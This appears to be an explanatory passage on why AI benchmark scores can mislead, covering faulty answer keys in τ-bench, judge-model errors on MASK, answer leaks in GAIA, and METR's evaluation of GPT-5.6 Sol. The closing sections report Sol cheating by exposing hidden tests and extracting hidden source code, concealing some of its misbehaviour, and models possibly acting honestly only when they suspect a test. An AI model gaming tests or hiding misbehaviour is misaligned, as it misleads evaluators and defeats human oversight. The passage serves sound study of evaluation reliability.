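Of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was much higher on this corrected set than on the full set, and predictability and safety were higher for almost all agents. Predictability improved because a confident agent looks overconfident when a wrong key marks its correct solution as a failure. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve, since an agent can fail against the same wrong key every time.

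Errors in the answer key also make very high scores suspicious. An agent that solves every task correctly loses marks wherever the key is wrong, so a perfect score suggests that the agent has learned the faulty answers.

Judge models make errors. On 150 MASK examples, the automated result agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time. Small differences between models on the leaderboard may therefore be due more to judge errors than to the models themselves, especially if the judge misreads one model's style more often than another's.

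Grading errors matter more as models improve. Suppose a model answers 59 of 100 questions correctly and 5 wrongly, roughly as Gemini 4 Carbon did, and a judge marks 3% of the correct answers as wrong. The model then appears to have made about 7 errors instead of 5, and its hallucination rate rises from 12% to 16%.

Evaluators also make mistakes when running tests. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly.

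### Leaked answers

If a model saw a test's answers in training, a high score doesn't show that it can work them out. Evaluators can check for this by keeping some questions private. AA-Omniscience has both public and private questions, and across 86 models the average net score was only 0.2 points higher on the private ones. So far, publishing some questions doesn't seem to have inflated scores.

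Agents can also find answers during the test. When the Princeton team examined the program in which they ran GAIA, they found three leaks:

- The folder that held each task's input also contained the correct answer.
- The names of attached files included the name of the benchmark.
- Agents that browsed the web sometimes went straight to copies of the test with its answers.

The team removed the answers, renamed the files and blocked the websites. Blocking websites is only a partial solution, because someone can always post another copy. The team had previously withdrawn some τ-bench results because, according to Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline*, one of its agent programs had given models worked examples taken from the test.

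### Models that recognise a test

A model could infer from the file names in GAIA that it was taking a well-known test. This matters in a test of ability mainly if the model then looks up the answers, but it matters in a test of honesty even if no answers have leaked, because a model might tell the truth only when it suspects that someone is checking.

Ren and colleagues tried to make MASK's situations realistic for this reason. They avoided prompts written by language models and stock names such as "John Doe" or "ABC Company", which can suggest that nobody will read the reply. Realistic prompts make a test harder to recognise, but evaluators can't be sure that a model hasn't recognised it. If the model writes out its reasoning, they can count how often it mentions being tested, as Apollo Research did with GPT-6 Astra, but the count would miss any cases where the model notices without mentioning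 it.

### Cheating

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much cheating can affect a result. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test or uses methods the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, Sol hid code that revealed the secret tests its work had to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent program, though it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

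The estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon depends on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The usual method of counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring how often a model does the work as instructed. It may underestimate what Sol could do if it had no way to cheat, because some of those attempts might then have succeeded. Counting cheating as success can overestimate a model's ability, since finding a hidden answer doesn't show that the model could have solved the task. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

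METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that Sol's abilities weren't far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review concerned confidential information and didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

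Sol also concealed some of its misbehaviour, and METR saw it reason about the test environment. METR was nevertheless reassured that OpenAI detected and reported such problems, since this suggests OpenAI would also notice more dangerous ones. If a future model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to hide them. Outside evaluators can't distinguish hidden misbehaviour from real improvement by testing the finished model, so METR says they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
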